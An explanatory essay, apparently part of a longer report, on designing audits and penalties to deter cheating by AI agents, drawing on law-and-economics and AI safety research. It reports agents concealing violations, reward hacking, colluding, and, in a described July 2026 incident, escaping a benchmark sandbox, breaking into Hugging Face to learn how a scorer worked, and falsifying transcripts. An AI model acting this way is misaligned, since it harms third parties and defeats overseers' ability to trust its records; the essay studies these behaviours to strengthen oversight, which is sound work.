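But tournaments depend on real competition. If one operator controls both sellers in the example, it can have each hide the full $100. Neither looks more suspicious than the other, and the operator makes an average profit of $50, the same as under random audits. If the sellers were competing, their combined profit would be about $8.

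## How the number of agents changes deterrence

In an audit tournament, a seller's risk depends on what its rivals do because the marketplace designed it that way. The same dependence appears without anyone intending it when there are more violations than staff can deal with. Suppose the marketplace has a screen that flags every violation, but its staff can pursue only 500 cases a day. They choose cases at random from those flagged, and every case they pursue ends in the $250 penalty. If sellers commit V violations in a day, and V is at least 500, the expected penalty for each one is

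(500 ÷ V) × $250

| Violations a day | Chance of pursuit | Expected penalty | Average profit from a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | $250 | −$240 |
| 5,000 | 10% | $25 | −$15 |
| 12,500 | 4% | $10 | $0 |
| 50,000 | 1% | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| 200,000 | 0.25% | $0.63 | $9.37 |

Cheating is profitable only when the marketplace has more than 12,500 violations a day, so sellers have a reason to stop cheating below that level and to start above it. The same marketplace, with the same staff and penalty, can therefore be stable at either almost complete compliance or almost universal cheating.

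Random audits avoid this problem as long as staff can act on every finding. With 10,000 random audits a day, each transaction has a 5% chance of being audited, no matter how many others are violations. But if everyone cheated, those audits would produce about 8,000 findings a day, and staff who could pursue only 500 would again be unable to keep up.

If the marketplace adds agents without adding staff, a smaller share of agents can push it into universal cheating. The tipping point would stay at 12,500 violations, which is 6.25% of today's 200,000 transactions but only about 0.6% of 2 million.

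Economists have modelled this overload since the 1980s, including in Schrag and Scotchmer's *The Self-Reinforcing Nature of Crime* (1997). Bond and Hagerty find in *Preventing crime waves* (2009) that multiple equilibria arise naturally when enforcers choose their resources in advance and cannot easily change them afterwards. A platform can quickly rent more computing power for AI auditors, but hiring and training human reviewers takes longer. Tipping is therefore most likely where a person has to approve each penalty.

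### Concentrating on one group at a time

*When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005) uses a parking example to explain how to escape the bad equilibrium. Each day, 1,000 commuters choose between paying $10 to park legally and risking a $30 ticket. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, the expected fine is only $3, so nobody switches to legal parking.

Four attendants would raise the expected fine to $12, and commuters would begin to pay for parking. Each commuter who paid would increase the risk for those who still didn't. Eventually one attendant would be enough again, so a temporary increase in enforcement could have a lasting effect. The marketplace could also increase enforcement temporarily, but if every seller were cheating at the start, it would have to pursue more than 8,000 cases a day, 16 times its capacity, until sellers noticed.

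Kleiman's cheaper solution is to have the single attendant start at the front of the car park and ticket every car there. Commuters who park in the first 100 spaces are certain to get a ticket, so they do better by paying. As they leave, the attendant can move further back, until the whole car park is covered. *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), by Kleiman and Beau Kilmer, recommends concentrating enforcement in the same way in criminal justice, to reach low crime with less punishment.

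The method works because announcing the order of punishment means agents can no longer rely on other offenders to lower their own risk. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the example of two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the authorities can punish only one person. If both break the rule, each expects to lose $7.50, which is cheaper than obeying. But if the authorities announce that they will punish Al first, Al will obey. Bob would then be certain to pay $15 if he broke the rule, so he obeys too, and the authorities punish nobody.

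The marketplace could put its 10,000 agents in a known order, perhaps by a public random draw, and enforce its rules on one group at a time, starting at the top. With 500 cases a day, it could pursue every violation by a group of 25 agents, but it would have to work through 400 groups. A 4% chance of pursuit is enough to remove the profit, though, because the penalty is 25 times the gain. With groups of 600, the marketplace could pursue about 4.2% of each group's 12,000 daily transactions even if all were violations, and 17 groups would cover everyone. The larger groups are faster if sellers respond to small differences in expected profit, but inattentive sellers would get a much clearer warning from the smaller ones.

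Staff can move on to the next group because the screen will show if anyone in an earlier group starts cheating again. A marketplace that relied on random audits would have to keep auditing the earlier groups, so it would free up much less capacity.

Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2022) proved a general version of the Al and Bob result in *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, then tested it on people recruited online. Each player in a group of ten owed 100 points and could settle for about 90. The experimenter could collect the full debt from only one of the players who refused. When the experimenter chose that player at random, 44% of players settled. Telling players their place in a fixed order raised the settlement rate by only 6.8 percentage points, which could have been chance. When players were also shown how their place changed as others settled, the rate was 31.8 points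 higher than under random selection, at about 76%.

In theory, the fixed order alone should have made everyone settle, but players would have had to work out what everyone ahead of them would do. The updates let them skip most of that reasoning. A marketplace should therefore tell each agent, or its operator, when it has reached the front of the queue.

*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) describes a field trial by the same researchers with 13,432 people who were late with their property tax in a district of Lima, Peru. The district could seize money from only about 400 taxpayers a month. In the control group, it threatened most people at once, as usual, then waited and seized money mainly from those who owed most. In the other group, it gave the 400 highest-ranked people a deadline of about six weeks, and moved others into their places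 as they paid.

The district carried out almost the same number of seizures in both groups, 533 with the new method and 531 with the old one. Over five months, the new method brought in 9.2% more tax, or 7.5% after correcting for the influence of large payments. It also used far fewer notices and legal writs.

This is good evidence that concentration can make better use of fixed capacity, but not that it can turn universal cheating into compliance. The district already collected most of its taxes eventually and knew exactly who owed what. Weakly enforced formal writs also prompted about as much payment as being placed in the top group. Kapon and colleagues take this as a sign that taxpayers may not have been weighing the true odds of enforcement.

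Agents that never respond to penalties also limit deterrence. In the model by Chassang and colleagues, if the authorities can collect from 10% of people and 20% are unable to settle, only the first half of the queue will comply, because each person who cannot settle uses up capacity that would otherwise go to people further back. Persistent offenders, like the agent that received almost all the sanctions in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, use up capacity in the same way. On the marketplace, 25 agents that cheated in every transaction would create 500 cases a day, enough to occupy all the staff. Removing such agents makes more sense than penalising them repeatedly.

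### When more monitoring produces more congestion

Cheaters may also respond to enforcement by changing their methods. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Ginger Zhe Jin, Daniel Sokol and Liad Wagman show that, when penalties are limited, a firm may never start the harmful conduct, may stop once the regulator recognises it, or may keep redesigning it.

In a simplified example, an operator makes $1,000 a day from a scam until the marketplace recognises it and imposes a $2,000 penalty. The operator can then spend $3,000 on a new version that the marketplace doesn't yet recognise. The original scam is profitable if it lasts more than two days. The new version is profitable only if it lasts more than five, because its earnings must cover both the redesign and a second penalty.

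| Days until recognition | What the operator does | Cases a year | Days of harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Keeps redesigning | About 18 | 365 |
| 10 | Keeps redesigning | About 36 | 365 |
| 4 | Stops after one version | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | Never starts | 0 | 0 |

Better monitoring that cuts recognition from 20 days to 10 reduces the operator's profit and doubles the number of cases, but it doesn't reduce the number of days of harm. Harm falls only when the marketplace recognizes the scam in less than five days. If AI then cuts the cost of redesigning the scam from $3,000 to $1,000, that threshold falls to three days. A marketplace that takes four days would again face constant redesigns, with about 91 cases a year from one operator.

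A companion article, *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, argues that what matters is how quickly an agency learns new patterns of conduct. It extends the argument to phishing, robocalls and investment scams.

False alarms add to the congestion when people have to review what AI flags, because reviewers spend some of their time on honest transactions. Suppose the marketplace's screen still flags every violation but also flags some honest transactions, and reviewers choose 500 of the flagged cases at random. Cheating becomes profitable once true and false alarms together exceed 12,500 a day.

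| Share of honest transactions flagged | False alarms a day if everyone complies | Violations a day at which cheating starts to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 12,500 |
| 1% | 2,000 | About 10,600 |
| 5% | 10,000 | About 2,600 |
| 6.25% | 12,500 | 0 |

At a false-positive rate of 6.25%, reviewers are so busy with wrongly flagged honest sellers that a cheat can expect to break even when nobody else is cheating. Above that rate, full compliance is no longer an equilibrium. A screen with a 5% rate would reach the same break-even point if the marketplace grew by a quarter, even if every agent remained honest.

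Missed violations do much less damage than false flags. If the screen misses a fifth of violations but flags only 1% of honest transactions, cheating becomes profitable at about 10,100 violations a day. That threshold is far higher than with a screen that catches every violation but flags 5% of honest transactions. Jin, Sokol and Wagman likewise conclude that the precision of AI screening matters as much as the intensity of detection when reviewers are scarce. The marketplace can also ask reviewers to start with the cases most likely to be real violations, although cheats may then learn to make their violations look doubtful.

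### What copies of one model have in common

All these calculations treat sellers as separate decision-makers, but many AI agents are copies. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. Copies with the same model, instructions and tools follow the same policy, so they tend to act the same way in the same situation.

Copies that share a policy are easier to audit than unrelated agents. Suppose the policy breaks the rules in a share v of transactions, and an audit detects a violation with probability d. A random audit of any copy then has the same v × d chance of finding a violation, so the number of audits needed doesn't depend on the number of copies. The 3,750 clean audits needed to show that violations are below 0.1% are enough for 100 copies or 100,000. That limit applies to every copy, including new ones that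 start work under the same conditions. In a marketplace of unrelated agents, it applies only to the average, and a few agents could break the rules much more often.

Pooling audits across copies also saves time. At about one audit per agent per day, a thousand copies would accumulate 3,750 audits in less than four days, while a single agent would need more than ten years.

But agents that share a model may still have different policies. In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, changing the instructions alone made some models break the rule. Auditing one operator's agents may therefore reveal little about another operator's, even when both use the same model. If 50 operators each run 200 agents with their own instructions, each group receives about 200 audits a day and needs 19 days to reach 3,750. If every agent has its own instructions, it again takes ten years to audit each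 one 3,750 times.

Copies can also diverge as they build up different memories or receive different kinds of work. Even identical copies may behave well throughout the audit period and then all break a rule in an unfamiliar situation. Auditing more ordinary days would not rule this out.

The marketplace has to know which agents are copies before it can pool their audits. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) suggest in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that platforms require operators to disclose details such as the model's fine-tuning and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives). The marketplace would need to verify these disclosures, because a dishonest operator could claim the clean record of somebody else's agents.

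Violations also accumulate faster when an agent has many copies. If the marketplace has a 4% chance of catching each violation, it will catch the first after an average of 25. An agent that cheats once a day takes 25 days to commit that many, while a thousand copies that each cheat once a day take about 36 minutes. The provider or operator can then correct all the copies with one update. But if the audit results take a day to arrive, the copies will have committed a thousand violations before anyone knows of the problem.

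One faulty update could also push the whole marketplace past its tipping point of 12,500 violations a day. If the update made a thousand copies of a model cheat in all of their 20 daily transactions, they would produce 20,000 violations a day, and cheating would become profitable for unrelated sellers too. Kleiman recognised that commuters could defeat his scheme if they all parked illegally on the same day, but thought this unlikely unless they held a meeting or formed a conspiracy. Copies of a model could all start cheating on the same day without doing either, because they would receive the same update.

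The marketplace can protect itself by treating violations with a common cause as a single case. If staff can trace the 20,000 violations to one update and suspend every affected copy, they will have almost all of their capacity left for other sellers. They should still check a few copies from different operators, in case the fault is in one operator's instructions rather than the model.

### Violations that take several agents

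Some violations can't be detected by looking at any single action. Suppose three agents want to improve their ratings. The first sells a product to the second, the second sells it to the third, and the third sells it back to the first. Each buyer leaves an excellent review. Every sale is genuine, so an auditor who looks at only one of them will find nothing wrong.

If the marketplace audits each transaction independently at a 5% rate, it has a 1 in 8,000 chance of examining all three of the scheme's transactions. If auditors who see all three recognise the scheme 80% of the time, and the scheme gains the agents $10 in total, the penalty would have to be $100,000 to deter it.

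Auditors could instead pick transactions at random and reconstruct the dealings around each one. If they picked any of the three sales, they would then find the other two, which raises the chance of examining the scheme to about 14% and lowers the necessary penalty to about $88. With the usual $250 penalty, the marketplace could pick only 1.7% of transactions, so each reconstruction could cost almost three times as much as an ordinary audit without raising the total cost of deterrence.

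In their survey of how human methods against collusion might apply to AI, Idowu and colleagues propose random audits alongside audits triggered by suspicious patterns, so that agents cannot learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. Auditors could also replay an interaction with some of the agents' communication removed. If three sellers kept prices high only while they could exchange messages, the messages probably helped them coordinate.

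High prices that persist in the replay are harder to interpret, because agents with similar training may choose the same price without an agreement, and simple pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and others in which a penalty for pricing above the market average sharply reduced this behaviour. A penalty on prices does not require proof of an agreement, but it could also punish a seller with an honest reason to charge more.

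Competition authorities often rely on members of a cartel to expose it. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess receives a reduced penalty or none. MAN revealed a price-fixing cartel among truck manufacturers in Europe and avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion.

Suppose two sellers each gain $10 from a scheme, and each faces a 2% chance of a $250 penalty. If both stay silent, each pays $5 on average. If the first to report pays nothing and keeps the $10, each does better by reporting, whatever the other does. Both would then race to report, each with an even chance of being first. Each would lose $115 on average, so they would do better not to collude.

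However, leniency works in this example only if reporting costs a seller less than the $5 expected penalty for staying silent. If the reporter has to return its $10 gain, two sellers who trust each other will say nothing. Random audits help by raising the expected penalty for silence.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018) studied schemes in which the reduction in each offender's sanction depends on their place in the queue to confess. It found that the race to confess leads to faster detection and stronger deterrence. A laboratory experiment, *Ordered Leniency*, confirmed that such reductions led participants to report themselves promptly.

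AI agents might not respond in the same way. Two agents that belong to one operator have no reason to report each other if the operator bears both penalties. Copies that belong to different operators might also expect to make the same choice. They would then stay silent, because each would make an average profit of $5 if both stay silent and an average loss of $115 if both report.

Idowu and colleagues raise further problems. Agents might file false reports against competitors, and checking these reports could overwhelm the platform. Agents might also collude and take turns confessing if the rewards were generous enough. On the marketplace, this would be profitable if the agent facing the $250 penalty could abandon its account and return under a new name. An agent that had learned by trial and error to keep prices high might not know that it was colluding, and so might have nothing to confess.

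Banerjee proposes a rule for pricing agents that doesn't depend on a confession. The platform promises to make up the lost revenue of the first agent that cuts its price, but only if the others retaliate with their own price cuts. In theory, every agent then has a reason to cut its price first, competition returns, and the platform never has to pay.

A platform can also make collusion harder to sustain by changing which agents meet. Idowu and colleagues cite work by Keppo and others in which having more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language models. A mixture of models would also limit the damage from one faulty update. But the platform would have to audit each model separately and would lose much of the saving from auditing copies of the same model.

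## Agents that can hide violations or alter records

So far, sellers in the marketplace have chosen whether to cheat, but not how well to hide it. The detection probability, d, has depended mainly on audit quality. A seller whose agent can delete a message or edit a log can also lower d, and tougher enforcement gives the seller more reason to do so.

In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, Malik (1990) studied offenders who can spend money to reduce their chance of being caught. Higher fines can encourage this spending, which is a cost to society, so the highest possible fine is not always best, although it often was in Becker's analysis.

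Suppose a seller can gain $10 from a violation and can carry it out in three ways.

| Way of violating | Cost of hiding | Chance that an audit recognises it (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Openly | $0 | 0.8 |
| Partly hidden | $3 | 0.4 |
| Thoroughly hidden | $8 | 0.05 |

With a 5% audit rate and a $250 penalty, the expected penalty for an open violation is $10, so the seller only breaks even. Partly hiding the violation costs $3 but reduces the expected penalty to $5, which leaves a profit of $2. An audit rate that deterred open violations therefore no longer deters sellers who can hide them.

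If the marketplace doubles the penalty to $500, thorough hiding becomes the cheapest option, at $8 plus an expected penalty of $1.25. The seller still makes 75 cents. Its profit falls by more than half, but the marketplace's chance of catching the violation also falls, from 2% to 0.25%, and the seller spends $8 on hiding instead of $3.

### Why stronger audits leave violations better hidden

Gans and Holden apply this reasoning to AI agents. In their model, the provider first commits to a lottery that selects the evaluator and to the size of the penalties. The agent knows the odds but not which evaluator is drawn. It chooses an authorised or unauthorised action and, if the action is unauthorised, how much to conceal. The selected evaluator then examines the surviving evidence, and the agent is penalised if that evidence reveals a violation.

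The next table gives the cheapest way to violate at each audit rate in the marketplace, using the same sequence and with the penalty back at $250.

| Audit rate | Cheapest way to violate | Hiding cost plus expected penalty | Chance of catching the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Openly | $2.00 | 0.8% |
| 5% | Partly hidden | $8.00 | 2% |
| 10% | Thoroughly hidden | $9.25 | 0.5% |
| 16% | Thoroughly hidden | $10.00 | 0.8% |
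| 20% | Thoroughly hidden | $10.50 | 1% |

More audits always make cheating less profitable, but they deter only sellers with small gains and lead the others to hide their cheating. A seller that gains $10 from cheating stops when the audit rate is just over 16%. A seller that could gain $30 would continue even if the marketplace audited everything, and it would hide its cheating thoroughly.

This makes audit results hard to interpret. If sellers committed 5,000 violations a day at both rates, the marketplace would catch 100 of them at a 5% audit rate and only 25 at 10%. Doubling the audits would look very successful, even though sellers were committing just as many violations. Gans and Holden cite a similar result by Langlais (2008), in which tougher policies can lead to fewer arrests even as people commit more crimes.

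Hiding a violation can also harm people who had no part in it. For instance, a seller might break into a buyer's account to delete a complaint. Gans and Holden show that stronger auditing can increase the harm that each remaining violator does to third parties.

### When rare audits still deter every agent

To deter a seller completely, the marketplace has to make every way of violating unprofitable, including the best-hidden one. If hiding costs h and leaves a detection probability of d, the condition is

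p ≥ (g − h) ÷ (d × F)

for each way of hiding. In the example, this requires an audit rate of 5% for open violations, 7% for partly hidden ones and 16% for thoroughly hidden ones. The marketplace needs the highest of the three, so the possibility of hiding raises its daily audit bill from $20,000 to $64,000.

A larger penalty can bring the cost of auditing back down. At $5,000, an audit rate of 0.8% is enough, which costs $3,200 a day, and a rate of 8.8% deters even a seller with a $30 gain. Larger penalties can therefore still replace audits, as Becker proposed, but they have to be larger than they would be if no seller could hide violations.

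Gans and Holden prove that rare audits can deter every type of agent, however much it would gain from a violation, if three conditions hold. Some evidence of the violation must survive any concealment, the agent must be unable to learn before it acts whether it will be audited, and the provider must be able to raise penalties beyond the loss of the task's reward.

The condition about evidence is the hardest to meet. Suppose the seller gains $10 from each violation and can spend $8 to erase every trace of it, so that d is zero. The seller then makes $2 per violation whatever the audit rate or penalty, because audits would find no evidence. If erasing every trace cost $12, no seller would do it for a $10 gain.

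These results assume that the agent knows the odds and weighs them correctly, and that the penalty matters to it. They also assume that the agent itself bears the cost of hiding violations, which Gans and Holden warn may not be true of AI. An agent that uses its provider's computing power to rewrite a log may pay nothing. If hiding were free in the example, deterring thoroughly hidden violations with a $250 penalty would require an audit rate of 80% instead of 16%.

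A provider could also train its agent to dislike risk. Suppose an exploit scores 1 with the usual evaluator and 0 with a stricter one that the lottery rarely selects, while honest work always scores 0.6. An agent that cares only about its average score will choose the exploit, but a sufficiently cautious one will choose honest work. However, caution also gives an agent more reason to hide any cheating it still does. If hiding raises the exploit's score with the strict evaluator to 0.7, after subtracting what the agent loses by hiding, the exploit scores higher than honest work with both evaluators, and no amount of caution will make the agent choose honest work.

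### What to do when evidence can be erased

The most direct remedy is to keep records that agents cannot change. The marketplace could log each transaction as it happens, on a system that sellers' agents cannot reach, and keep its own copies of messages from both sides. If sellers could then hide violations only partially, the audit rate could be 7% instead of the 16% needed when they can hide them thoroughly, saving $36,000 a day. The records would be worth even more if sellers could otherwise erase everything, because no audit rate would work without them.

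Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, draws the same lesson and thinks companies should examine where they store agents' records and who can change them. He also notes that Gans and Holden's results are theoretical predictions and that nobody has tested them in a working company network.

The marketplace could instead reduce the gain from a violation. If holding each payment until the buyer confirmed the goods cut that gain from $10 to $7, an agent would lose money by paying $8 to erase the evidence. A 4% audit rate would then deter the other ways of violating. Raising the cost of erasing evidence above $10 would also deter erasure, but the marketplace would still need a 7% audit rate to deter partial hiding.

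Rewarding honest behaviour has the same effect on a seller's choice as reducing the gain from a violation. Gans and Holden cite Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in which a better legal alternative reduces both crime and efforts to avoid detection. But a $2 bonus for every compliant transaction would cost the marketplace almost $400,000 a day, about as much as auditing every transaction. A provider that gives training credit instead of money avoids this expense.

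### The Hugging Face incident

Gans and Holden use the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 as their case study. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and submit a code as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped onto the public internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

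Many of the agents had already obtained valid codes in a way their instructions prohibited. OpenAI's grader checked only the codes, so the agents could have submitted them and received credit. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify cheaters, although no such check existed. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

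The agents therefore looked for ways to defeat a possible audit, and broke into another company's systems in the process. Gans and Holden's model predicts this harm to third parties when the threat of an audit is strong enough to make evasion worthwhile but too weak to stop the violation.

At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified actions. The falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to spot. Some agents also wanted to remove earlier evidence that they had seen a prohibited code, but METR found no case where one succeeded. METR could not rule out subtler tampering.

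On this evidence, the record of the main violation survived. Gans and Holden conclude that their other two conditions failed, because disqualification was too small a penalty and the grader was fixed in advance, which made it worth learning about.

The number of agents made the second failure worse. About 1,200 agents exchanged information on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. If it costs $9 to learn how a fixed scorer works, one agent might not bother, but 700 agents that share the answer pay just over a cent each. Sharing helps agents less when a separate random draw decides whether each action is audited, because they can't use the result of one draw to predict the next.

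OpenAI also had warnings that did not lead to a lasting response, and even well-recorded findings do not deter violations unless consequences follow. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, OpenAI found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. It took the service offline and fixed the weakness, but resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

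### How much credit an agent needs for stopping

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Credit for stopping would have given agents an alternative to cheating on these tasks, but such credit has to be large.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models this choice during training. In an example with numbers close to the paper's, solving a task earns a reward of 1. The agent's payoff falls by 0.05 for honest work, by 0.01 for cheating and by another 0.02 for hiding the cheating. A monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of hidden cheating, and the developer withholds the reward when it catches cheating. The average payoffs are as follows.

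| Choice | Task can be solved | Task cannot be solved |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.95 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Hidden cheating | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The penalty deters cheating on solvable tasks, where honest work earns the highest reward, but on impossible tasks it replaces open cheating with hidden cheating. An agent unsure which kind of task it has will cheat in secret if it thinks the chance that the task is impossible is above about 8%, because the average reward for honest work is then below 0.87.

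A fine on top of the lost reward could also stop hidden cheating, but it would have to be more than 8.7 times the reward because the monitor catches so little cheating. The fine would also require a monitor that flags hidden cheating more often than honest work.

Credit for reporting that a task cannot be done must therefore exceed 0.87, almost as much as the reward for solving it. But if a report always earned 1, agents would report every task as impossible, including those they could solve for 0.95, so Hochberg's developer checks a share of the reports and gives no credit for false ones.

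With a credit of 1, checking about 14% of reports removes hidden cheating in this example. If the developer checks fewer, agents give up on more tasks that they might have solved. If it checks 20%, agents that see an 8% to 35% chance that the task is impossible find reporting too risky and go back to cheating in secret. The developer would struggle to find the right share, because it depends on how often the monitor misses hidden cheating.

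The order in which the developer introduces the penalty and the credit may matter too. Hochberg introduced both at the same time in a simulation where a single network handled every kind of task. By the end of training, reports had not replaced hidden cheating in about half the runs with one training method and in all the runs with another. When the credit was available from the start of training, reports replaced hidden cheating in nearly all runs. OpenAI has announced that its graders will reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In Hochberg's model, whether such a reward works depends on how close it is to the reward for success.

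### Penalties on what the auditor reads

METR's investigators could reconstruct the agents' motives because the agents wrote them down. Many agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. Results from Google suggest that a developer could easily lose this kind of evidence.

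Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61% over the run. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

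If the 26% increase is in the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. An auditor who searched only the reasoning would have reported an improvement while shortcuts were becoming more common.

In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The model didn't need a plan to deceive. A model loses reward by giving up a shortcut but not by leaving out a sentence, so training changed what the model wrote. In Malik's terms, the cost of avoidance was close to zero. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

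OpenAI similarly leaves training rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a sample, according to Hochberg, so that training does not favour behaviour the monitors miss. But a finding that carries no penalty doesn't deter violations. A platform could base its penalties on evidence that is hard to fake, such as what the buyer received, and use the agent's reasoning only to decide where to look and to estimate how common violations are.

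Penalties do not always make matters worse, however. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which coding models could earn rewards by passing the tests they saw while failing others. Every run penalised the model when a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, detected signs of deception. Scores on the two sets of tests differed by more than 30 percentage points in 46 of the 86 runs with the smallest penalty and in 13 of the 90 with the largest. For comparison, Hochberg used another 29 runs without a penalty, 21 of which had gaps that large.

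Larger penalties were therefore associated with better behaviour overall, but a low probe score was still a poor guide to any single model's behaviour. Of the 119 runs that the probe scored as clean, 75 had gaps of more than 10 percentage points.

Hochberg suggests comparing the usual monitor with an independent one that plays no part in penalties or training, to tell whether violations have stopped or only become harder to see. Suppose 2% of transactions contain hidden violations, and ordinary audits detect 10% of them while an independent audit, based on bank records, detects 60%. The ordinary audits will find violations in 0.2% of transactions and the independent ones in 1.2%. If sellers had stopped cheating, both would find none. The comparison works only if the marketplace knows both error rates, and it fails if sellers have learned to evade both kinds of audit.

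### Lower penalties for agents that report themselves

An auditor can also obtain evidence by reducing the penalty for those who report their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that the state can offer offenders who come forward a penalty equal to, or just below, the average penalty they would face by staying silent. Since offenders expect to lose about the same either way, the offer does not encourage more offences. The state no longer has to find those who report, and they no longer risk a much larger fine. Unlike leniency programmes for cartels, which rely on members informing on each other, this works for an offender acting alone.

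In the marketplace, a seller who commits an open violation at a 5% audit rate expects to lose $10. If the marketplace charges $9.90 to anyone who confesses, sellers who violate for a gain of $12 will report every violation. The marketplace must still audit 5% of the sellers who stay silent, so if 5,000 sellers confess, it can skip only about 250 of its 10,000 audits, which saves $500. It benefits more from learning of all 5,000 violations, instead of about 200, because it can then refund the buyers.

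Hiding limits how much a seller will pay to confess. A seller that can partly hide a violation expects to lose only $8 by staying silent, so it won't pay $9.90 to confess. It would confess for $7.90, and it would also stop spending money on hiding. But a seller that gains $10 from each violation would then keep $2.10 every time it confessed.

Gans and Holden find the same conflict when an agent that has broken a rule must decide whether to disclose the violation or continue. The fine must be low enough for the agent to disclose but high enough to deter violations, and sometimes no fine does both. They solve this with a separate penalty for continuing. Suppose erasing the evidence costs $8 and removes every trace of the violation, but an audit has a 10% chance of detecting that the record was tampered with. With a 5% audit rate, a $400 penalty for tampering adds $2 to the expected cost of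 staying silent, raising it to $10. A $10 charge for confessing then removes the profit from violating without driving sellers to stay silent. If the tampering also left no trace, penalizing it would have no effect, and erasing the evidence would have to cost at least $10 for the same charge to work.

Self-reporting suits the operators of AI agents fairly well. They can search their own agents' logs more cheaply than the marketplace can, and they care about the difference between $10 and $250. An operator might run its own random audits to find violations to report. An operator might also confess to misdescribing a product to draw attention away from a larger fraud, so a confession should reduce the penalty only for the violation it describes.

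It is less clear that a reduced penalty would persuade the agents themselves. An agent that doesn't recognise its action as a violation cannot report it, and one that finishes its task before any audit may have nothing to lose by staying silent. A reduced penalty would also have come too late for the July agents that thought a scorer would disqualify them for what was already in their transcripts, unless confessing could have restored some of their credit.

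False reports are a smaller danger here than when agents get credit for stopping. With that credit, an agent gains by falsely reporting that a task is impossible, so Hochberg's developer has to check such reports. A seller that falsely confesses to a violation pays $10 and gains nothing. But if a provider rewarded its agents for confessing, instead of only charging them less, agents could earn the reward by inventing violations or by committing minor ones in order to report them. The provider would again have to audit a share of the confessions.

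## Penalties that an agent, its operator or its provider can bear

A seller will pay $10 to confess only if getting caught in an audit would actually cost it $250. In practice, every sanction has a limit that depends on who bears the loss and what they own. The example so far has ignored this limit by assuming that the marketplace can collect any penalty it announces.

| Sanction | Who loses what | How behaviour changes | What limits the loss |
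|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | The model loses reward | Training adjusts the model | No financial limit, but it works only during training |
| Suspension or removal | The operator loses future profit from the account | The agent leaves, or the operator fixes it | The cost of opening another account |
| Lost reputation | The operator loses customers or gets lower prices | The operator protects its record | The value of future business under that name |
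| Forfeited deposit | Whoever paid the deposit loses it | The operator weighs the risk | The size of the deposit |
| Fine | The operator or provider loses money | The firm changes its instructions, checks or model | The assets that a court can reach |

A provider can make a penalty in training as large as it likes, because it writes the agent's objective. But a marketplace that catches an agent breaking its rules can't change the model behind it. It can only send the finding to the provider, which might use it in training a later version.

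Removal and lost reputation deter an operator more when it expects to do more future business. At a 5% audit rate, where each violation has a 4% chance of detection, removal deters a $10 violation only if the account would have earned at least another $250. An account that earns $5 a day would take 50 days to earn that much. Neither penalty does much to deter an operator that plans to close its account the next day, because it has almost no future earnings to lose.

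Reputation has some effect among human traders. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites two studies of the auction site eBay in which negative comments seemed to lower selling prices for at least some kinds of product. It also reports that, after a mix-up, one buyer received a cheque for more than the purchase price and a request not to leave a negative comment. The threat to the seller's reputation got the buyer compensated, but it also kept the incident off the seller's record.

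### Violators who cannot pay

A person is judgment proof if they can't pay the damages a court awards against them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens deterrence. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since they will lose $30,000 either way. They may therefore take up an activity that does more harm than good, or spend too little on making it safe.

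If the marketplace can seize only a seller's $50 deposit, the seller can't lose more than $50, whatever penalty the rules set. To deter a $10 violation, the marketplace must then audit 25% of transactions, which costs $100,000 a day. If it audited only 0.25% because its rules set a $5,000 penalty, the seller's expected loss from a violation would be ten cents.

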